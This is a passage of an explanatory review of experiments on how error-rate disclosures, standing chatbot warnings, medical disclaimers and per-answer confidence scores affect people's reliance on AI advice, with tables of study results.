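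The figure made a difference because it changed which decision was right. When Bhattacharya and colleagues asked the uninformed participants how many of the five guesses the AI had got right, they typically said three. Someone who expects an AI to be right 60% of the time has good reason to take its advice on a task this hard. But on the 20% adviser's transcripts, people's own first guesses were right 28% of the time, so anyone who learned its true accuracy should have stopped switching to its guesses.

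With the 40% adviser, people were about as accurate as the AI but thought they were more accurate. Participants rated their confidence in each first guess from 0 to 100, and earned more if their confidence matched their results. Across the whole study, they were 62% confident on average and right 35% of the time. This is more direct evidence of overconfidence than the loan or puzzle experiments offered. To people who think they are right about 60% of the time, a 40% adviser seems clearly worse than their own judgement, and those who knew its accuracy switched less.

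Overconfidence also explains why the 60% figure had no measurable effect. The figure matched what people already expected of the AI and was no higher than their confidence in themselves. People who knew it would have got 60% right by copying all the AI's guesses, but they got only 46%. Disclosure corrected over-reliance on the poor adviser but did not change under-reliance on the good one.

The size of the benefit with the 20% adviser is also less certain than it first seems, although the reduction in switching is well established. Both groups finished with about 25% of their answers right. Out of 455 answers per group, the number right fell from 137 to 116 in the uninformed group and from 116 to 114 in the informed group. The informed group had fewer right answers before the disclosure, probably by chance, so it had fewer to lose. It switched 62 times, compared with 98 in the other group.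 If its switches had been as harmful on average as the other group's, it would have lost about 13 right answers instead of two. The informed group lost 19 fewer right answers than the uninformed group, and less switching can account for only about eight of those.

Even the informed participants couldn't make full use of the figure. An adviser that picks the right contestant out of three only 20% of the time is worse than a random guess. Each of the two contestants it rejects has a 40% chance on average of being the real one, so participants would have done best to avoid its pick. But they could submit only their own guess or the AI's, so those who had agreed with it couldn't change their answer.

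### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested disclosure on a much easier task. In their first experiment, 175 students diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Some students were told that mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and others that mostly light cells did. An AI's verdict appeared above each of 60 pictures, and it was wrong on all ten that had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The students then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

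Before starting, one group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong". Another read that 80% were correct, and a third read no figure. The researchers had rounded the error rate up from 16.7%.

In two further experiments with adults recruited online, the AI instead always misclassified pictures with 60% dark cells. Some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or mistaken recommendations. The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of picture the AI always got wrong.

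| Experiment | What participants read | Participants | Errors while the AI advised | Errors afterwards, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 59 | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 100 | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 98 | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 81 | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 84 | 35% | 24% |
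| 3 | General warning, never had the AI | 78 | 4% | 6% |

The first experiment shows that "20% wrong" can work better than no figure. It does not show that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct", although the abstract says that stressing the risk of error reduced reliance on bad advice more than stressing accuracy did. The researchers split the ten pictures with wrong advice into two blocks of five. In the second block, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure, whose errors had risen since the first block. The "80% correct" group did not differ significantly from either of the others. The groups did not differ measurably in the first block or after the AI was gone.

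Other evidence on the wording is mixed. Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how people used an automated aid. But Vicente and Matute also describe experiments by Kim and Song that found no difference between "20% error rate" and "80% accuracy". People accepted an AI's suggestions less often after reading either one than after reading no figure.

The figure probably did not work by teaching people the error rate, either. At the end of the first experiment, the students estimated what share of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. Their estimates averaged 27.3% in the "20% wrong" group, 35% in the "80% correct" group and 22.3% in the group with no figure. The group with no figure came closest to the true rate, yet it had followed the most bad advice. Those students evidently noticed that the AI was often wrong and still accepted its wrong answers.

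A more plausible explanation is that the message made students look at the picture before accepting the AI's recommendation. Looking was usually enough to get the answer right, since people who never had the AI misclassified only 4% of the critical pictures in the third experiment. An AI that is wrong 20% of the time is much less accurate than that, and checking it takes only a glance, so by the rules in the first section the students had reason to check every recommendation.

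The second experiment supports this explanation. The general warning contained no number, but it reduced errors from 30% to 17%, which is close to the difference between "20% wrong" and no figure. The two experiments drew participants from different populations, so the comparison is rough, but a reminder to be careful may explain most of the effect in both.

In the third experiment, the same warning barely helped people while the AI was advising them. They misclassified 32% of the critical pictures with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vicente and Matute conclude that a simple message may not be enough and a more prominent one may be needed. They don't identify why the warning worked in one experiment and failed in the next.

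They do argue that the warning stopped people from adopting the AI's bias. Once the AI was gone, of the people who had used it, only those who hadn't been warned made significantly more errors than people who had never used it. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this protection is weak. When the pictures had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so that neither answer was right, both groups that had used the AI leaned towards its mistaken verdict more than people who hadn't.

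The AI did help on pictures with 40% dark cells, which it classified correctly in the third experiment. People without it made errors on 13% of these pictures, compared with 3% to 5% for people who had it. But this gain was much smaller than the loss on the pictures it got wrong. Over all 60 pictures, people working alone made errors on about 3%, and people with the AI on about 6%, whether or not they had read the warning.

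Warnings may also lead people to ignore good advice. That disadvantage is hard to see in this task, because people who can do a task almost perfectly lose little by ignoring good advice. In the first experiment, no group misclassified more than 7% of any type of picture on which the AI was right, so the message did no visible harm there. People who need the advice may lose a lot. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was fair.

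### Choosing which AI to use

In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer, loans and fake hotel reviews, earning 10 pence for each right answer. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AIs. If they delegated, the AI's answer became final before they saw it. They then learned whether the answer was right, and ten new AIs appeared for the next decision.

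Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Economists call products whose faults buyers can't see "lemons", and the researchers varied how many of the ten AIs were lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy on a test, which was about 90% for every good system and a third of the bad ones. The other bad systems scored about 65%, so participants could use the test to rule out two-thirds of the bad systems but not the rest.

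The next table compares people who saw the accuracy figures with people who didn't. The chances of a right answer are calculated from the design, assuming that people without the figures pick a system at random and people with them pick at random among the systems labelled 90%.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance of a right answer, no figures | Chance of a right answer, with figures | Delegations to bad systems, no figures | Delegations to bad systems, with figures |
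|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 32.1% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 56.6% | 34.6% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 92.2% | 84.5% |

The figures helped people avoid bad systems in all three markets. People who saw the figures got about 1.2 more decisions right out of every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used the accuracy figures less effectively as bad systems became more common, but the figures also became less informative. With six bad systems, two of the six systems labelled 90% accurate are bad, so a person who picks among those six at random will choose a bad one 33% of the time. With nine, three of the four labelled 90% are bad, so the share rises to 75%. Participants' actual shares, 34.6% and 84.5%, were not far above these. With three bad systems,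 participants chose a bad one less often than the 12.5% expected from random picking, which the design doesn't explain.

The accuracy figures had no measurable effect on how often people delegated. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. When six systems were bad, delegating had a 45% chance of producing a right answer without the figures and a 65% chance with them. A typical participant should therefore have worked alone without the figures and delegated with them, but people delegated about half of these decisions either way.

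People learned only a little from experience about when to delegate. Over the 30 decisions, participants who saw only names came to delegate more often when three systems were bad and less often when nine were, but these changes were much too small. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve measurably, despite feedback after every decision.

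A final group of 30 people faced nine bad systems and one good one, but a second label, for data quality, let them identify the good one with certainty. They delegated more than people who saw only names or accuracy figures in the same market, and only 7.7% of their delegations went to bad systems. But they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and because of this reluctance they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control or lingering distrust as reasons, but did not test these.

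The overall error rates clearly helped people choose between systems. The study can't show that they are less useful for judging a single answer, because it had no condition in which people did that. There is still reason to expect this, since the rate differs between systems but is the same for every answer from one system.

Outside the laboratory, the comparison is only as reliable as the tests behind it. A third of the bad systems in this market had scored about 90% on a test but were right on only 15% of the participants' decisions. With real systems, the gap between test scores and everyday accuracy is usually smaller, but providers can still choose tests on which their systems score well.

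### Knowing the rate without knowing where the errors are

As with the icing and frost figures, the people who benefited in these three studies had a good alternative that was easy to use. The game-show participants had already made their own guesses, the students could look at the picture, and the people choosing between systems could click on a different one. The disclosure gave them a reason to prefer the alternative, either by lowering their opinion of the AI or by reminding them to be careful.

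The game-show figure was also more relevant than a published error rate usually is, because it described the same five answers people were judging. But people who knew the AI was right about one transcript out of five didn't know which one. If they kept all their own guesses, they lost its one right answer unless they had also guessed that transcript correctly. With the 60% adviser, someone who correctly decided to copy all its guesses would still have submitted two wrong answers.

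The AI was always wrong about one type of picture and always right about the other five, so the students' figure was misleading. "20% wrong" suggests that each recommendation has a one-in-five chance of being wrong. The students could make up for this because they could see the colours for themselves. A doctor with 60 hard-to-read scans who knows only that the AI is wrong about 20% of the time would have to re-examine all of them to find the ten mistakes.

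## The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes

The standing notice beneath a chatbot's answers tells people that it makes errors but not how often. If the notice changes what people do, it probably does so by reminding them to be careful. The general warning in the tissue-picture experiments seemed to do this once, but it barely helped when the researchers tried it again.

### Medical students who disagreed with ChatGPT

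The most direct test used the wording of the real notice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three short case descriptions, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback under ChatGPT's name explaining why the other was correct, and could then switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

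Students switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% switch without a notice, that range allows for about 8% to 32% switching with one.

The researchers also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses. Because neither answer was clearly wrong, the trial measured whether students took ChatGPT's advice, but not whether they over-relied on it or caught its errors. A good notice would make people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject right advice more often, but this trial could not detect that effect.

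Kıyak and colleagues think the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that another caution could hardly lower their trust. As evidence, they cite the students' weight of advice, a measure of how far people move from their first answer towards the adviser's, which was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research. But a student with two options can only move all the way or not at all, so the 0.15 appears to be just the switching rate. A student who became much less sure but kept her diagnosis would count as having ignored the advice. Even so, if the students rejected about 85% of ChatGPT's suggestions, there was little reliance for a warning to reduce.

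The notice may have made some students think more. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the students with the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those without it. The difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.059).

### Rating true and false answers

An experiment has to include both accurate and inaccurate answers to test whether a warning helps people tell them apart. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate 18 answers to general-knowledge questions on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The researchers generated the answers with GPT-3.5, a much older model than current ones. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained blatant ones. One blatant fabrication described something white as neon green and a "closely guarded secret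 of space agencies". For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

| Type of answer | Average rating, no warning | Average rating, warning | Recognised as false, no warning | Recognised as false, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 | – | – |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 | 25% | 32% |
| Blatantly false | 2.56 | 2.30 | 48% | 57% |

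This is unusually good evidence for a general warning, since the warning lowered ratings of false answers but not of true ones. The warning was the same for every answer, so it can't have identified the false ones. It probably made people read more closely, and the false answers contained flaws they could notice. When Nahar and colleagues asked participants how they had recognised fabrications, most mentioned unverifiable claims, logical errors or a lack of common sense.

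The warning helped only a little with subtle fabrications, which matter most because they are probably more like a good chatbot's mistakes than the blatant ones are. People who saw it still missed about two-thirds of them. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment were false, so suspicion was far more useful than it would be with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time. People who saw the warning also clicked "dislike" on false answers more often, but they were as willing to like and share them as people who did not see it.

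A disclaimer had almost no effect in an online experiment in Germany in which everything the chatbot wrote was true. The 508 participants read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some had first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. They rated its trustworthiness and the credibility of its answers about the same as the others did. This is consistent with the ratings of true answers in the table, but it doesn't show that the disclaimer would have no effect on ratings of false answers. Many participants may not have taken in the disclaimer, because 55% failed a question about whether they had received information on the data sources. But the results were much the same without those people.

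### Reminders to verify

Ratings don't show whether people make better decisions. The 400 participants in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* each answered two difficult questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had selected or altered the advice so that about half of it was good and half bad. For a quarter of the participants, all advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem.

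The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, people count as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

| Task | Quality of the advice | Followed it, no reminder | Followed it, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-school questions | Right | 66% | 71% |
| Law-school questions | Wrong | 56% | 44% |
| Jars | Better than the person's estimate | 80% | 74% |
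| Jars | No better | 61% | 53% |

On the law-school questions, the reminder made people more selective. They were 1.62 times as likely to follow right advice as wrong advice, up from 1.17 times without the reminder. Neither of the other two interventions in the experiment, one of which highlighted uncertain words, measurably improved this ratio. On the jars, people with the reminder tended to follow both good and bad advice less, and the ratio hardly changed (from 1.32 to 1.38).

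The difference between the tasks may come from how well people could check the advice. The researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so they could check it only by thinking again. Rereading an argument may reveal a flaw, but looking longer at a photograph of a jar doesn't show the beans in the middle.

The law-school result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and was one of many comparisons. The reminder did not measurably improve the accuracy of people's final answers. Each participant saw it only four times, and the researchers expect people to stop noticing it with longer use, as they do with browser warnings.

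In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tried a similar reminder in a university database course, where 199 students completed an assignment with access to a GPT-4-based tutor. For some students, the tutor ended each response with a reminder to be careful about its accuracy. The reminder was part of the answer and its wording varied, so students may have found it harder to skip than a fixed line at the bottom of the screen.

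On the question that the researchers analysed, the tutor was often unhelpful or misleading, and students' scores fell after they used it. Students with the reminder lost an average of 0.05 marks out of 1 and the others lost 0.14, a borderline difference (p = 0.06). Across all students, confidence in the answer rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale as scores fell. The smaller loss with the reminder doesn't show that it made students better at spotting the tutor's errors, because the tutor did more harm than good here and ignoring it at random would also have helped.

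In the comments Bo and colleagues collected afterwards, no student mentioned the reminder. Students asked for statistics on the tutor's accuracy, a confidence percentage for each answer, and citations they could follow. Some did not want to be responsible for checking, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would be the tutor's "and not on me".

### An instruction to stay sceptical

A firmer instruction might do more than a mild reminder. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested this at Paderborn University in four experiments with 131 people in total. In two experiments, participants sorted geometric shapes into two types by rules they had to work out. In the other two, they judged whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone, then returned on another day to do it with advice from what they thought was an AI. The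 accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in three steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

Before the second session, all participants learned that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. The researchers told one group to use its classifications, and the other to use them but remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on them.

Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, on which guessing scores 0. Participants averaged 0.95 alone and 1.83 with the advice. The advice improved the sceptical group's score by 0.85 and the other group's by 0.89. The paper's abstract describes this difference as worse performance, and its discussion as no change with a slight tendency to worsen. The discussion is closer to the truth, because a gap of 0.04 at this level amounts to about half a percentage point of accuracy.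 The direction of the effect also varied, as the instruction seemed to help in one of the four experiments.

There is clearer evidence that the instruction made people benefit less from correct advice. The sceptical group gained about 0.13 less from it than the other group, a difference that was probably not due to chance. Wrong advice harmed both groups about equally. The sceptical group's final answers agreed with 44% of the wrong advice, compared with 46% in the other group.

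Participants noticed when the advice got worse. They reported less trust and more distrust afterwards, but once the advice improved again they performed as they had at the start. Both groups knew that errors were possible, so the experiments compare a strong warning with a weak one rather than with no warning. Participants also read the instruction only once, before they began, whereas a chatbot's notice stays on the screen.

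### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A general notice is meant to create doubt, but having an AI's answer available can remove doubt that people would otherwise have had. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI that the researchers chose because it got almost all of these questions wrong.

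In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, the researchers also paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. Saying "I don't know" did not change their pay.

| How people got the AI's answer | Money at stake? | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right answers, no AI | Right answers, AI |
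|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Right answers fell by more than half when no money was at stake, so the AI must have led some people to give up answers they knew or could have worked out.

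In the fourth experiment, people were somewhat more careful when they saw a reminder of the payments with every question. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions on average, instead of 5.3, and gave more right answers. But they still said "I don't know" only 8% of the time. At those rates, a person with the AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions and a person without it about 3 cents, while someone who always said "I don't know" would lose nothing.

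The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants probably didn't know that. Under this payment scheme, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who expects an AI to be right 60% of the time should submit its answer. As with the game-show adviser, people may have been using the AI reasonably, given a false belief about it. The experiments also don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily if the AI were usually right.

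None of the five experiments included a warning, so they don't show directly what a notice would do. But losing money on every wrong answer is a stronger reason for caution than a notice, and most people answered anyway. They needed to know that this AI was bad at small visual details in films, which they could not have learned from a notice that it can make mistakes.

### How much evidence there is against general warnings

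The June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues, the broadest assessment so far, found the weakest and most mixed effects for general warnings, but only three of its eighteen studies tested a general warning or disclaimer: the trial with medical students, the experiment with law-school questions and jars, and a study of AI-generated misinformation. The review doesn't list the experiment in which a warning improved people's ratings of true and false answers. Including it would have made the evidence look more mixed but less weak.

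The reviewers classify all three studies as examining reliance, not scepticism or verification. So it is unclear whether the medical students who saw the notice felt no extra doubt, or reconsidered and reached the same diagnosis. Blanchard and colleagues recommend separately measuring doubt, attempts to check and successful checks, for example by recording whether people open a source.

The reviewers also suggest that an organisation's advertising may undo the effect of its notice. A company that promotes its assistant as reliable encourages customers to treat the answers as already checked. A notice also seems to offer little legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

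### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots used to include another general warning in some medical answers, saying that an AI is not a doctor. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from several companies 500 common patient questions, three times each. The warning appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% from the 2024 models and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

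The starting point is uncertain because the study included only one model from 2022, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model's use of disclaimers also varied widely by topic, from 81% of its answers about mental health to only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't match the paper's results for individual models. One of the four models from 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type, which would put the average for all four at about 10%.

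Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, and chatbots still give that advice very often. For *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) sent 227 real patient questions about undiagnosed symptoms to four models in July 2025. In 97% of the 908 answers, the model indicated that the patient should consult a professional, and the advice was more pressing when the symptoms were more urgent. Such advice is more useful than a statement that the model is not a doctor, because it gives the patient something to do and varies with the case. But it reflects how dangerous the symptoms are, not how likely the answer is to be wrong.

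Both studies used the companies' programming interfaces, so they don't show whether the standing notice on a chatbot's website has changed.

Sharma and colleagues want developers to put disclaimers in every medical answer. They argue that people may mistake a fluent answer for one that a clinician has approved, and that even an accurate model is no substitute for professional advice. They did not test whether disclaimers prevent this mistake, and the experiments on general notices give little reason to expect that a sentence shown every time would help much. They also propose adjusting the disclaimer to the seriousness of the case, the potential for harm and the chance that a user will misunderstand. This is more promising because it would make the disclaimer more like a per-case signal.

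They also found that models that diagnosed more accurately from images tended to include fewer disclaimers, which they regard as a safety concern. But warnings ought to become rarer as errors do, provided they stay on the answers most likely to be harmful.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots don't add disclaimers more often to riskier answers. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 300 answers about low back pain and found health disclaimers in 83% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Grok 4 included none with the images, although a wrong diagnosis from an image can be just as harmful. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) used ten fictional cases of acute eye problems. For DeepSeek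 R1, it found almost no correlation between how often the answers to a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so a patient could not reliably have judged an answer's risk by whether it had a disclaimer.

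## A confidence figure beside each AI prediction

If every answer carries the same notice, people can't tell which answers to doubt. Systems that choose among fixed options, such as "true" and "false", usually calculate a probability for each option. They can show the probability of the chosen option, known as a confidence score, beside every prediction. This score serves the same purpose as the pilots' icing graph, and it is easier to obtain than a measure of confidence in a chatbot's free text.

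### More trust in surer predictions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early test in which 72 people predicted strangers' income levels with help from a model. According to *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), participants tended to trust predictions with confidence scores above 80% and to be sceptical of those below 60%. Designers hope people will use the scores this way, but the participants' decisions were no more accurate, because they and the model tended to fail on the same cases. When a low score made them doubt the model, their own answer was often no better.

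Suppose a model is right on 90% of cases where its confidence is high and 60% where it is low, with equal numbers of each. A person who is right on 70% of both kinds should follow the model when its confidence is high and keep her own answers when it is low. She will then get 80% right overall, compared with 75% for the model alone. But suppose the low-confidence cases are harder for her too, so that she is right on 85% of the first kind and 55% of the second. Her own accuracy is still 70% overall, but she should now follow the model every time, so the confidence figures no longer change any of her decisions, even though they are as accurate as before.

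The effect of showing confidence also varies with the system. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, asked 135 people to each sort 192 distorted images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. For each image, they answered alone, saw an AI's advice, answered again and then learned the right answer. Each person was assigned one of three AIs. About half saw only the AI's top choice, while the others saw its confidence in every category as a shade of green.

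| Accuracy of the AI | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of switching | Effect on the odds of a right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well below people's | +56% | −23% |
| About the same as people's | +41% | No clear effect |
| Above people's | −30% | +14% |

For someone who would otherwise get 60% right, these changes in the odds would mean getting about 54% right with the worst AI and 63% with the best. Showing confidence made people switch to the worst AI's answers more often. With the best AI, they switched less often but did better, perhaps because they could see when its confidence was low and keep their own answer.

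Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that the worst AI's scores misled people because those scores were the poorest match for its real accuracy. The experiment can't confirm this, because the AIs differed in both accuracy and the quality of their scores. The green display also showed people the AI's second and third choices, which gave them more answers to switch to.

### Calibration and discrimination

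Confidence scores can be poor in calibration or in discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that prove right at that confidence. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overconfident model that forecasts a 90% chance of rain on days when it rains only 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows ten answers and the scores that three imaginary systems give them.

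| Answers | Right or wrong? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| 6 to 8 | Right | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 9 and 10 | Wrong | 80% | 60% | 50% |

System A gives each of its ten answers a confidence of 80%, and eight are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it has no discrimination, meaning that its confidence figures don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A user who sees 80% beside every answer learns no more than she would from a stated overall accuracy of 80%.

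System B is also perfectly calibrated, because all five answers at 100% and three of the five at 60% are right. Its scores show the user which answers might be wrong. System C is badly calibrated, because every answer at 60% is right and every answer at 50% is wrong, but its scores perfectly separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

Researchers often measure calibration by the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each level of confidence. The gap is zero for A and B and 42 percentage points for C. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUC is 0.5 for A, 0.81 for B and 1 for C. Ten answers would be far too few to estimate either measure for a real system.

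Suppose these are yes-or-no questions and the user has a 70% chance of getting each one right, whether or not the system does. With A, she should always follow the system, which will get her eight right. With B, she should keep her own answer whenever the score is 60%, and she will average 8.5. If she takes C's scores literally, she will always trust herself and average seven. But if she learns what C's scores mean, she can get all ten right by reversing the answers marked 50% and accepting the rest.

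Good discrimination can even make up for lower accuracy. A system might be right on only 75% of questions overall, but always right on the half where it is confident and right half the time on the rest. The same user would get 85% right with its help, compared with 80% with system A. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) works out when such reversals should happen, and reports an experiment on perceptual judgements in which they did.

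### Learning what the scores mean

Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, so it matters whether people can learn to correct for bad calibration. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots, along with an AI's guess about which colour was more common and its confidence in that guess. Participants judged whether each guess was right, then learned the answer. The colours were equally common, so the confidence score was the only useful information.

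The AI was right half of the time, and someone who made perfect use of its confidence scores could have correctly judged whether a guess was right 97% of the time. But for some participants, the researchers made the scores too high, too low or the reverse of what they should have been.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
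| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People soon learned to allow for scores that were too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to adjust to, and 44% of the people who saw them failed to get more than 60% right over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Poor calibration may therefore do little lasting harm if people quickly find out whether each prediction was right. But many users of AI advice don't find out, and real scores rarely separate right predictions from wrong ones as well as these did.

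People may also follow confidence scores that are a poor guide to whether the AI is right. Fregosi and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a scripted AI that was right on ten of them and showed high, medium or low confidence. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice on the eight puzzles where the AI's confidence was high when it was right or low when it was wrong. It rose by only 2 points on the seven puzzles where the AI's confidence was high when it was wrong or low when it was right.

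The researchers call this a difference in calibration, but by the definitions above it is closer to a difference in discrimination. Every participant saw a mix of both kinds of puzzle, so high or low confidence was a good guide only 8 times out of 15, but it still influenced them.

Improving calibration alone may not change decisions much. Nizri and colleagues showed people a model's forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan. Recalibrating the rain model cut the average gap between its forecasts and the true frequencies from about 9 percentage points to less than 1. But people's decisions followed the forecasts significantly more closely only after the researchers also adjusted the displayed figures to offset people's tendency to underweight high probabilities. For example, they showed about 90% when the real figure was 80%.

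This correction is a deliberate exaggeration, and Li and Steyvers' results suggest that people who get regular feedback will learn to discount it. Decisions that follow the forecasts more closely aren't necessarily better. Nizri and colleagues describe a couple who might move their wedding indoors if the chance of rain were only 30%, so it would be sensible for them to respond to 40% and 90% in the same way.

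### Fact-checking with a calibrated score

A confidence figure beside each prediction can improve decisions only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The user must also make different errors from the AI and have a better option than following its advice when confidence is low. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a large experiment that met these conditions.

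In the first stage, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. Beside each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated against the known answers. Participants earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance to win another $20. They could also search the web, which GPT-4o could not do in this experiment.

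Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But when the AI's figure was 50%, so that copying it would have been right only half the time, they got 62% right. When the figure was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied it.

They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's confidence figure was 100% than when it was 50%. This would have been sensible if they had then accepted the AI's verdict, but they still overruled it too often.

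Agarwal and colleagues tested whether people undervalued the AI or overvalued their own information. They compared judgements people made with and without the AI's figure, and estimated how much weight people gave each source and how much they should have given it. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with only 0.1 points for correcting their neglect of the AI.

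These estimates depend on assumptions about how people combine information, and the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. But the raw answers also suggest overconfidence. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true.

The earlier study found the opposite in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. If so, a clearer display of the AI's confidence would help radiologists more than amateurs.

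### Leaving people the uncertain cases

If people do worse than an AI when it is confident, an organisation can stop asking them about those cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to accept the AI's verdict automatically when its figure was below 33% or above 69%, and send the remaining statements to people along with the figure. They then tested this policy and four others on new participants.

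| Who decides | What people see | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The AI's figure | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | The AI's figure, simplified to three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | Only the share of true statements among those they judge | 74.7% |
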